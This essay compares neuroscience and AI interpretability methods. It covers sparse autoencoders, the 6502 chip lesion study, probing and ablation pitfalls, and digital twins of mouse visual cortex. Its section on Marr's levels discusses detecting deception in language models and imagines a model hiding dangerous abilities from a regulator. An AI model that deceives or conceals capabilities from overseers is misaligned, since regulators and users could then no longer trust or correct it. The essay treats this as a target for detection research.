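*h* ≈ *Dz*

Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of *z* is that feature's strength. There are many more features than activations, but nearly all the entries of *z* are zero. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) described the 2,304 activations in one layer of Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

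Olshausen and Field's algorithm searched for the best *z* separately for each image. A sparse autoencoder learns to produce it in one step, by multiplying the activations by a second set of weights *W*, adding constants *b*, and cutting negative results to zero:

*z* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*)

Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to minimise

*L* = ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + *λ* Σ|*z*ᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations (versions used in practice also add a constant to *Dz*). The second penalises activity in *z*, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. TopK designs drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest entries of *z*.

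### Three features in two units

A small example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features. The best it can do is to spread their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

*f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *f*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read the features back, project the activations onto each direction (multiply the matching entries and add) and set any negative results to zero.

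| Active features | Activations | Projections onto *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ | After cutting negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and the cut removes it, leaving an exact answer. When two are active, each halves the other's reading. When all three are active, the activations cancel and the information is lost. How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 1 per cent of the cases where at least one is active. If each is active half the time, the share is 57 per cent, and the layer is useless for storing all three.

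Olshausen and Field's slower search would handle the second row almost perfectly, because the correct strengths (1, 1, 0) have the least total activity of any non-negative strengths that build (0.5, 0.87) from the three directions. A sparse autoencoder gives up some of this accuracy for speed.

The same row shows why the decomposition need not be unique. The point (0.5, 0.87) has length 1 and lies midway between the first two directions. An autoencoder with a spare feature could point that feature in this direction and represent the activations with one feature of strength 1 instead of two, which would halve the penalty on activity. If the first feature stands for "red" and the second for "square", and the two often occur together, training will favour a feature for "red square", even though the network built its activations from two separate parts.

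### What sparse autoencoders have and have not recovered

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of the features were shared. They also trained nine autoencoders on a smaller model, and about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single run misses features that a person would find interesting. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

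*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the differences in features between runs less worrying. The paper reports that the features that recur from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The other features matter little individually, but groups of them cover the same few dimensions in every run. This suggests that each unstable feature is one arbitrary way of dividing up a real subspace of the network's activations.

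A feature with an obvious meaning can still fail to respond to texts that fit that meaning. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it. These texts may all mention watermelons even if the feature doesn't respond to every mention of watermelons. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature, then measured the feature's sensitivity, meaning how often it responded to the new texts. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Most features did well, but average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, so the problem may get worse with scale. A feature meant to flag harmful requests could miss many of them if its sensitivity were low.

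The most direct test is to apply the method to activations whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. Four leading designs each explained 71 per cent of the variance, which would normally be considered a good score, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common. However, Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent between runs on real models. The difference could arise because the simulation supplied the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, which are unknown for real models.

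For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some of the weights at random values or kept them close to random values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

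This shows that researchers cannot use the usual scores to tell whether an autoencoder has found a network's real features. It doesn't show that trained features are no better than random ones, because the handicapped versions could still learn a good deal. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also list several 2025 studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than other methods on practical tasks. On present evidence, sparse autoencoders are useful for generating hypotheses about what a network represents, but researchers should confirm those hypotheses with other methods.

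### How much neuroscience has left to offer here

Interpretability already uses many ideas from neuroscience. The mathematics of sparse coding is thirty years old. Probes, lesions and stimulation have artificial versions, which are often better than the originals because a researcher can reach every unit. Attribution patching goes beyond anything possible in a brain. This does not show that AI has absorbed most of what neuroscience can offer interpretability, and some of the overlooked work is outside neuroscience. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe how researchers who study language models from a linguistic perspective accused mechanistic interpretability researchers of rediscovering their methods.

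*Towards a Unified Interpretability* argues instead that many approaches in each field remain unknown in the other. Its examples include topology, statistical physics and the geometry of curved surfaces in activation space. It gives no case where one of these explained something about a language model that existing methods had missed.

There is better evidence that neuroscience can help researchers decide what to look for. Han and colleagues took their four kinds of task from decades of brain imaging. An algorithm that grouped the 46 tasks by shared neurons alone largely reproduced those four kinds, with an agreement of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Someone without that background would have had little reason to separate physical from social reasoning. The aphasia test was similarly useful because clinicians had already worked out how to describe different kinds of failure, whereas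 an AI benchmark gives only a score.

Neuroscientists also have long experience with false positives. Wu and colleagues conclude that research of this kind lacks adequate controls and comparable measurements more than it lacks interesting phenomena. They recommend using separate data for selection, shuffling labels, and checking results in several models, all of which would be familiar to anyone who has analysed brain scans. AI researchers can adopt all of this from published work, so it is a good reason to hire neuroscientists or read their papers, but a weak reason to pay for new brain recordings.

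## What a finding inside a network proves

Good controls can catch a false positive, but they cannot show that a method finds the mechanism researchers want. Testing that requires a system people already understand, and no brain is understood well enough. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore analysed a computer chip as if it were a brain.

### A chip studied as a brain

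The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. A group of enthusiasts removed its casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring of all 3,510 transistors. They used this connectome to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so they studied the chip as it started each one.

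Engineers know what a correct explanation of the chip looks like. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. A successful method would lead researchers towards some part of this description.

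An algorithm designed for connectomes used the wiring diagram to sort transistors in one region of the chip into types by their connections. Some types made sense, such as one that stored digital states and two that mostly turned a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the types alone were not enough to explain what the circuit computes.

Jonas and Kording then ran a lesion study, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of the three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the other 385 stopped one or two games. Each of these 385 does part of a simple job, such as adding two bits, which one game needed while starting and another did not, so calling some of them Donkey Kong transistors, as a neuroscientist might, would be misleading.

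"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" plots tuning curves for the transistors in a chip running video games. It counts each switch from off to on as a spike and compares the spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong tuning, some with a single peak like a cell in the visual cortex. None of the five transistors shown in the paper directly helps set the brightness. The tuning probably arose because different stages of a game differ both in brightness and in what the chip is computing.

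They also looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the number that switched on together did not follow the pattern that independent transistors would produce. Weak correlations add up across many pairs. Suppose 64 transistors are each on a tenth of the time, so about six are on at any moment. The standard deviation of that number is 2.4 if the transistors are independent, but 4.9 if every pair correlates at just 0.05. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in recordings from neurons and have often taken it as a clue to how neurons interact. In the chip, very simple interactions produce it. Average activity in small areas of the chip also had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, and these were by-products of the computation.

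Another common method, Granger causality, tests whether the past of one signal, *X*, helps to predict a second signal, *Y*. The researcher predicts *Y* from its own past, then from the past of both, and compares the variance of the errors:

*G* = ln(*σ*²(*Y* alone) / *σ*²(*Y* with *X*))

If adding *X* reduces the error variance from 4 to 3, *G* is ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If *X* does not help, *G* is 0. Jonas and Kording applied the method to five areas of the chip. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, and that the decoders influence the status bits. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

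Finally, they analyzed all 3,510 transistors at once, rewriting their activity as a sum of a few patterns. The activity during Space Invaders gave six patterns, which they compared with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are true, but a clock only sets the pace of a computation, so finding it does not reveal what the chip is computing.

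### Why the methods failed, and the replies

Jonas and Kording's failure cannot be explained by a shortage of data, because their data were complete and free of noise. One cause was the behaviour they chose to study. Starting a game involves many kinds of operation, and comparing games does not isolate any one of them. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single sum. The chip also consists of modules within modules, but they looked for a flat list of parts or for linear combinations. Nor did they start from a hypothesis. They say that testing a structure would be fairly easy if someone first had a way to guess it, and that a search for an adder might succeed. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a research hospital in Chicago, acknowledged that they did not try every method neuroscientists use. The study is therefore evidence against collecting data first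 and looking for a mechanism afterwards, but weaker evidence against using the same tools to answer a specific question.

Rafael Yuste, who develops recording tools at Columbia, gives the usual defence of collecting more data in The Atlantic's *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners*. He says neuroscientists do not yet understand the brain because they could not record whole circuits, which was like watching television one pixel at a time. The chip study is a problem for this defence because Jonas and Kording could record the whole circuit. In the same article, John Krakauer of Johns Hopkins replies that replacing "neuron" with "circuit" repeats the mistake, and that researchers have to understand the behaviour first.

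Other critics object to the comparison itself. Terrence Sejnowski called it "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. A small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications, whereas brains evolved. Brains also vary in their responses, and when one circuit fails another can often take over. This variability and redundancy should make a brain harder to analyse than a chip, so they do not explain why the methods failed there.

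Sejnowski's better point is that a chip's software is separate from its hardware, while in a brain "the software is the hardware". *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist who writes as vigji, develops this argument. Engineers made the layers of a computer independent so that any program can run on the same transistors, and there is no reason for a transistor to correspond to anything in Donkey Kong. Learning can improve a brain or an artificial network only by gradually adjusting its parts, so the parts come to reflect the outside world. That would explain why the same tools find so many meaningful units in trained networks, and why researchers can steer a network's behaviour by changing those units.

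This is a good reason to expect more from the tools when researchers use them on networks, but it does not show that the resulting explanations are correct, since the tools also produced tidy tuning curves for the chip. The blogger accepts that nobody can explain a brain or a language model as exactly as an engineer can explain how turning a key starts a car.

Anthony Zador, who later led the NeuroAI roadmaps, was sympathetic to the study. He told Science News in 2016 that it was unclear whether current methods would ever show in a fundamental way how the brain computes, but that "the right dataset will be useful". NeuroAI depends on such data being useful, because engineers can borrow a principle only after someone has extracted it from the data.

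### Artificial networks as a test bed

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks, which are closer to a brain than the chip is. Unlike the chip, they learn their connections, and some predict recordings from real neurons. Lindsay does not require the network to work as a brain does. A useful method should reveal something about two animals of different species even if they solve a task differently, and it should do the same for a network that does not violate the method's assumptions. Lindsay later wrote a second paper on the idea with the computer scientist David Bau. Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* quotes them as expecting such work to provide "a much-needed test" of neuroscience's methods.

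Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, and Lindsay counts this as an advantage. A researcher who knows the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. Simple artificial data also favours methods that find simple mechanisms. Lindsay would instead check a method by applying it, turning the result into a hypothesis about how the network works, and testing a prediction from that hypothesis on the network. If the prediction fails, the method has produced a false explanation. The researcher cannot blame the failure on an unrecorded region or a stray chemical, as neuroscientists often do, because everything in the network is open to inspection.

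Early results cast doubt on selectivity, a popular measure in neuroscience. Lindsay's team found units in an image network that responded only to certain objects, but tracing the flow of information showed that these units were unrelated to the network's overall ability to recognise things, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*. Lindsay also cites work on recurrent networks in which the geometry of representations depended partly on features unrelated to the network's function, which is a problem for representational similarity analysis because it relies on this geometry. Analysing how the same networks' activity changed over time gave more consistent results.

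An experiment can support a false explanation when rival explanations predict the same result. Suppose someone believed that one of the chip's transistors was specific to Donkey Kong. They could predict that removing it would stop Donkey Kong and leave Pitfall running, and this would happen every time even though the belief was wrong. Only a prediction that rival explanations do not share would expose the error, such as that the transistor will be idle in every other game.

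Tests with a known answer are therefore still needed, and several exist for networks. In tests on artificial activations, most designs of sparse autoencoder recovered few of the true features. Tests on artificial judgements found that a flexible comparison can pick the wrong vision model. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether the standard comparisons could identify known networks put in the place of the brain, and found similarity scores of limited use for recognising the larger features of a network's design. All these tests share the drawback Lindsay describes, since a researcher has to choose the answer in advance and may choose one simpler than anything in a real brain or language model.

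### Information that a system does not use

When nobody knows the answer, researchers have to be careful about what each kind of evidence supports. Hu and colleagues use cases from both fields to set out rules for this.

Research on both brains and language models supports the distinction between information that an observer can decode and information that the system uses. Researchers can use activity across much of the visual system to tell what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require, and a probe's accuracy in decoding a property is a poor guide to how much that property affects the model's behaviour.

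A probe and an ablation can together mislead a researcher about whether a network uses a piece of information. Suppose a network computes 2*a* by adding the activations of two units, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, where *b* is irrelevant. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the activations are 4 and 2, and the output is 6. Changing *b* to −1 makes the activations 2 and 4, so the output is still 6. Yet a probe can recover *b* exactly by taking half the difference between the units, and switching off the first unit when *b* is 1 lowers the output from 6 to 2. A researcher with only these two results might conclude that the network uses *b*. The right test, which Hu and colleagues recommend, is to change the information itself and leave everything else alone.

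### Parts that matter, and what they do

An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once. If researchers destroy the region permanently, the song deteriorates for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect does not measure the region's own contribution and, taken alone, would make the region look indispensable.

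In artificial networks, the error often goes the other way. When researchers ablate an attention head (one of the units of a transformer that moves information between words), later components partly make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of the right word, and later components add 1.5 points more when it is removed. The score falls by only 0.5, so the head looks a quarter as important as it is. The amount of repair varies from one input to another, so researchers cannot correct for it with a fixed factor. Unlike the finch, which needs time to recover, the network compensates within a single pass, with no change to its weights.

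Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a component performs, then predict what an intervention should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. For example, if an attention head is thought to copy names, removing it should impair name copying without affecting verb endings.

Even a correct list of parts and their jobs may not explain how the parts work together. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a study of mice that had to remember a planned movement briefly before making it. During the delay, neurons in a motor area on each side of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. Each side might have maintained this activity alone, both might have held copies, or each might have needed the other. Briefly silencing one side disrupted its activity, which soon returned to the right pattern. When researchers silenced both sides, the activity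 did not recover before the delay ended. If each side could restore itself, it should have recovered in both experiments. The researchers concluded that either side can hold the plan, and that the connection between them lets an undisturbed side restore the other.

In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a comparable case of organisation, a circuit in the language model GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to supply "Mary". One group of attention heads detects that "John" occurs twice, a second steers later heads away from that name, and a third copies the name that is left. Because this account gives each group a role, rather than only showing that all three matter, it implies that removing the second group should make the third start copying "John", and that the model should still detect the repetition if the third is removed.

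The mouse result required silencing two areas together, and Neuro4ML, an online neuroscience course, suggests that lesioning several parts at once may be more informative than lesioning one. But a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and the 6502's transistors form about 6.2 million pairs, so researchers need some idea of how the network is organised before they can choose which pairs to test.

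### Results that depend on the measure

The choice of measure can also change which component appears more important. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that activation patching results vary with how researchers alter the input and which score they use. Suppose that removing component A lowers the probability of the right word from 0.99 to 0.95 on one prompt, and removing component B lowers it from 0.60 to 0.40 on another. B has the larger effect on probability, 20 percentage points against 4. But A has the larger effect on the odds, because removing it cuts them from 99:1 to 19:1, a factor of about five, while removing B cuts them by a factor of just over two. Both measures are valid, but a paper that reports only one could give a misleading ranking.

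Brain imaging has the same problem. In a 2020 project that Lindsay cites, 70 teams analysed the same brain scans and came to noticeably different conclusions because they made different choices about the analysis.

Researchers also choose the unit of explanation, and they tend to assume that a mechanism exists at whatever level their method gave clear results, such as the neuron, the feature or the circuit. Hu and colleagues want them to treat this assumption as a hypothesis and check the neighbouring levels. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode the details of a task after excluding every neuron selective for them. In language models, the algorithm that a circuit carries out can stay much the same through training and across model sizes even when different components carry it out, so a study of the components alone would detect only the change.

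These rules are sensible, but only precedents support them. Nobody has compared researchers who followed them with researchers who didn't. The history does suggest that interpretability could have saved time, since research on vision networks moved from studying selective units to using interventions and studying whole populations, much as neuroscience had before it.

### Deception at Marr's three levels

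Two papers from 2024 argue that researchers should organise their questions by Marr's levels before choosing a method. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi et al. (2024) point out that critics of interpretability raise problems cognitive neuroscience has already had to face, and they propose a general framework for building mechanistic explanations. He et al. (2024) concentrate on the methods available at each level, and their main example is a model that deceives people.

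| Level | Questions about a deceptive model |
|---|---|
| Computational | What counts as lying or deception in an AI system? What function does it serve, and what determines whether the model lies or answers truthfully? |
| Algorithmic | How does the model represent the truth and the intention to deceive? How do these combine to produce an answer? |
| Implementation | Which layers, units or attention heads carry out the algorithm? Are they in one place or spread through the network? |

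He and colleagues call the top row "perhaps primary", although they found it the least studied of the three in the literature. It matters because a researcher who cannot define deception may build a detector for something else. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual philosophical definitions, in which to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally and to lie is to assert something one does not believe. A model that makes a mistake, tells a joke or writes fiction produces false statements without doing either. If a researcher trains a probe on true answers and on false ones that the model gave when told to lie, the probe might respond to falsehood, to the instruction or to an intention to mislead, and its accuracy on similar examples would be the same in each case. Adding honest mistakes and fiction to the examples would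 help separate these possibilities.

Such distinctions have already changed experiments. In 2023, papers including "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" reported that probes could read from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes failed on some new kinds of statement, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide what it does. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and changed the activations to test whether this affected the model's answers.

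Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. Parts of the prefrontal cortex become more active when people deceive, but He and colleagues report that researchers still debate whether these areas cause the deception.

The significance of a finding also depends on the circuit's function. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all lead a model to withhold information. With the first, the model hides dangerous abilities from a regulator. With the second, it withholds the home addresses of public figures. With the third, it declines to diagnose chest pain and tells the user to get emergency help. A detector of withheld information might flag all three, but only the first is a reason for alarm.

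Behavioural studies can also keep researchers from searching for a mechanism that isn't there. He and colleagues cite research on language models that decode simple ciphers. The models' answers depend partly on how probable the decoded text is, as one would expect of systems that learned to predict words, so researchers looking for a general decoding circuit might not find one. In hearing research, behavioural findings successfully guided the search for a biological mechanism. Experiments in the 1930s showed that people locate a sound partly by the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a neural mechanism that could measure this difference, which gave physiologists a specific mechanism to look for.

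### The case for starting at the bottom

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki recommends that researchers first document what neurons do and then ask what functions that activity could support, rather than start with a function such as "memory" and look for its mechanism. He argues that such words come from everyday psychology and may not match anything the brain does, so researchers who start with them may find only mechanisms they already had in mind. The same risk applies to "deception" in a language model, whose internal processes may not match human psychological categories.

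Some of the best work on artificial networks was bottom-up. Research on curve detectors, for example, started with individual units and weights and did not need a theory of what vision is for. But the researchers already knew what a curve was and could see whether a unit responded to one. A mechanism for planning or deception is harder to recognise by inspection.

Researchers also start with some knowledge of an artificial network at the top level, since its builders choose the objective. He and colleagues accept this but doubt that knowing the objective is enough. Saying that a model predicts the next word explains about as little about its arithmetic as saying that memory helps an animal reproduce explains about the animal's memory.

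A more radical view is that neither order will lead to a simple account. Timothy Lillicrap and Kording have argued that many current approaches may be unable to deliver what neuroscientists want. Some researchers would rather explain brains and networks by their architecture, objective and learning rule than by the algorithm they end up with. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a mathematical theory of training that would be to interpretability as physics is to biology. Interpretability researchers could use the theory to test assumptions they often take for granted, such as the assumption that a circuit occupies a small part of a network, but not to determine what a particular circuit means. Lindsay replies to the pessimists that a trained network should have some description shorter than a list of all its weights, and that neuroscientists would need to know if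 extensive analysis found none.

Williams and colleagues see no need to pick one level for every purpose. They doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, and would judge each division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control. On that view, researchers working from the bottom up might find a pattern of activity that precedes misleading answers, and engineers could use it as a warning without an agreed definition of deception. To claim that the pattern was deception, researchers would still have to show that it was absent when the model was mistaken or writing a story.

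## Interpretability methods applied to brain data

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes bringing methods from mechanistic interpretability back to neuroscience "to enable a virtuous cycle" between the two fields. The roadmap also describes a plan to build a model of an animal's sensory system that is as robust as the animal, use interpretability methods to find out how the model works, and build the same mechanism into AI.

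Researchers mostly apply these methods to artificial networks trained on brain recordings, because they have far less access to an animal's brain. An explanation of such a network may not be true of the brain. How much that matters depends on whether the claim is about what a neuron responds to or about how the brain produces the response.

### How a digital twin is made

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, describe the digital twin of the mouse visual cortex used in the MICrONS programme. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice that watched videos while free to walk on a treadmill. The model has four parts. The first uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position. The second converts running speed and pupil size into a signal of the animal's state. The third, called the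 core, turns the video into visual features. The last is a readout for each neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the core's features at one place in the visual field:

*s*ᵢ(*t*) = Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ · *φ*ₖ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, *t*)

Here *φ*ₖ is the strength of feature *k* at time *t*, (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) is the location that neuron *i* responds to, and *w*ᵢₖ is the feature's weight for that neuron. The predicted response depends on the sum *s*ᵢ. Each neuron has 512 weights and two coordinates of its own, and all the neurons share the core. According to *Author Correction* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2026), the working model actually contains four such cores and averages their predictions.

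Sharing the core saves recording time. Wang and colleagues trained a core on more than 900 minutes of neural responses to video from eight mice, froze it, and fitted only the rest of the model to new mice. Models with the shared core needed less than half an hour of recordings to score above 0.65 in all four new mice, where 1 is the noise ceiling, while models trained from scratch needed over an hour. The shared-core models also did better on kinds of stimulus absent from the training data, such as moving dots and drifting stripes.

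The team tested whether the twin could replace a standard experiment by measuring the tuning of about 30,000 neurons in three other mice, then repeating the measurements on the twin. For the 11 per cent of neurons that the twin rated most selective for orientation, the two estimates of the preferred angle differed by a median of 4 degrees. For a broader group of 43 per cent, the median difference was 7 degrees. Unrelated angles would differ by a median of 45 degrees. The twin had learned only from natural videos, so this is good evidence that it captured real properties of the neurons, at least the strongly tuned ones.

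A twin also allows experiments that no animal could undergo. The MICrONS researchers got an average of only 42 minutes of usable recordings from each of the mouse's 14 scans and then had to cut up its brain to map the wiring, but they can still show the twin new images.

The twin's readout weights contain some information about anatomy, although its training data had none. From a neuron's 512 weights, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas the neuron came from 68 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It identified the neuron's type, out of 11 types defined by shape, 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. Cell types lie at different depths and image quality varies with depth, so the classifier might have been detecting depth. But adding the weights to a classifier that already used depth improved its predictions. Comparing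 the weights with anatomy is a useful check because the electron microscope images are independent of the model. Still, 32 per cent accuracy is too low to identify any particular neuron's type with confidence.

### Designing images for a neuron

Researchers can use a twin to design an image that should drive a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* describes an early version of the method. As in feature visualisation for artificial networks, it starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels, here to move the neuron's predicted response towards a chosen level. To find the strongest response, a program keeps moving the image uphill:

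*x*(new) = *x* + *η* · ∂*r*/∂*x*

*x* is the image, *r* is the neuron's predicted response and *η* is the size of the step.

An attacker uses nearly the same procedure to make an adversarial example, so the designed image might exploit a flaw in the model and fail to excite the real neuron. Researchers test this directly by showing the image to the animal. They call the full cycle of recording, modelling, designing and testing an inception loop.

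In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used the loop to find out how much an image can change while a neuron keeps responding. On the first day they showed a mouse 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1). Overnight they trained a set of networks to predict the responses, and designed the image predicted to excite each neuron most. They then designed 20 variants of each image, as different from one another as possible, that were each predicted to produce at least 85 per cent of the original image's response. On the second day they showed these images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons.

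The team could hardly have answered the question with ordinary photographs. When they ran 41 million pieces of photographs through the model, it predicted a response that strong for only 0.006 per cent of them. At that rate, a session with 5,100 photographs would include, on average, fewer than one such image. Showing all 41 million to a mouse at the experiment's pace would take about 14 months without a break.

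The team first tested the method on simulated cells with known properties. It correctly showed that the simple cells needed one exact pattern of stripes, while the complex cells still responded when the stripes shifted position. In living mice, the variants produced 75 per cent of the response to the best image, averaged over 500 neurons in eight animals. The model had predicted 85 per cent, a small but statistically reliable overestimate.

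Many of the neurons had a receptive field in two parts. One part must contain a fixed pattern for the neuron to respond, while the other can contain any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They tested it in mice with several kinds of image. The table gives the average response to each kind as a share of the response to the original variants.

| Image shown to the mouse | Response |
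|---|---|
| Fixed pattern in one part, pieces of texture in the other | 86% |
| Pieces of texture over the whole receptive field | 31% |
| Best image altered in random directions | 55% |
| Natural image pieces similar to the best image | 63% |

The last two kinds of image were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than the variants were, but the neurons responded less to them. The neurons therefore do not simply tolerate any small change. Both parts of the receptive field matter. The response fell to 74 per cent when the researchers blanked out the fixed part of the best image, and to 33 per cent when they blanked out the other part.

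The team also designed the images with different network architectures and methods, and the results stayed similar. This suggests the results aren't an artefact of one model, but all the models could have learned the same error from the same recordings. The living neurons' responses are therefore the stronger evidence. Electrode recordings, which don't depend on calcium signals, gave similar measures of invariance.

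Ding and colleagues suggest that these neurons help the mouse detect the edges of objects. To test the idea, they replaced the birds and backgrounds in a set of photographs with stripes and searched for the picture that each neuron would respond to most. That picture contained an object boundary for 99 per cent of neurons, compared with less than a quarter of simulated simple and complex cells. Although a test in mice supported the neurons' two-part structure, this search used only the model's predictions, so their role in finding edges is still a prediction.

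For their last analysis, the researchers could not test images on the MICrONS mouse because it was dead. They instead used its digital twin to estimate each neuron's invariance, compared the estimates with the wiring, and found that neurons tended to be more invariant than the neurons that sent them signals. To check the procedure, they repeated it in three living mice, where variants designed with the same kind of twin produced 80 per cent of the best image's response. The procedure is less reliable for individual neurons. The diversity of a neuron's variants correlated at only 0.46 between the twin-based model and a model trained directly on responses to photographs, so the wiring result is more credible as an average over many pairs of neurons than for any one pair.

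### Does the inside of a twin resemble the brain?

The closed loop tests the model's output, but a twin can predict a neuron's responses without computing them as the brain does. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied the inside of the MICrONS twin as a physiologist might study an animal. They presented moving stripes and dots, recorded the units' activity at each stage, and compared it with recordings from the mouse retina and V1.

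The twin's recurrent stage, which carries information forward in time, resembled V1 most. Its average score on four measures of similarity was 0.53, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 for the earlier stages and 0.38 for the readout. The early stages were also unlike the retina. They contained groups of units that responded strongly to everything, and the retina has no such cells. Units in the readout fell into separate clusters, with nearly identical responses within each cluster, whereas the properties of V1 neurons vary gradually. Bertram and colleagues call the model a "partial digital twin". They suggest adding recurrence to the early stages and limiting the number of features in the readout.

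The cell-type result does not depend on any cell in the brain computing the model's features. The readout weights describe a real neuron in terms of those features, so the weights can be related to the neuron's anatomy either way.

Twins can also predict neural activity equally well but have different internal representations. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, 2026) trained eight models on the same recordings from three freely moving mice, changing only the part that processes the image. They then used linear probes to read visual information from each model. The table compares two of the models.

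| Measure | Earlier mouse model | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with recorded responses | 0.527 | 0.533 |
| Detecting a faint target | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Identifying one of eight orientations | 0.776 | 0.614 |

A neuroscientist using these models to study how V1 represents orientation could reach different conclusions depending on which one they chose, and could not use the prediction scores to decide between them. Across all eight models, however, those that predicted better also tended to have better probe results, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.88. Prediction therefore narrows down the possible internal representations but does not identify a single one.

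Models of the human brain have the same problem, since many different networks can fit the same fMRI data. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* acknowledges this. It reports that networks trained only on fMRI scans accurately predict activity in areas selective for faces, bodies, words and scenes, but it uses prediction only to validate its models before examining what they respond to.

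### Sparse features in a model of mouse recordings

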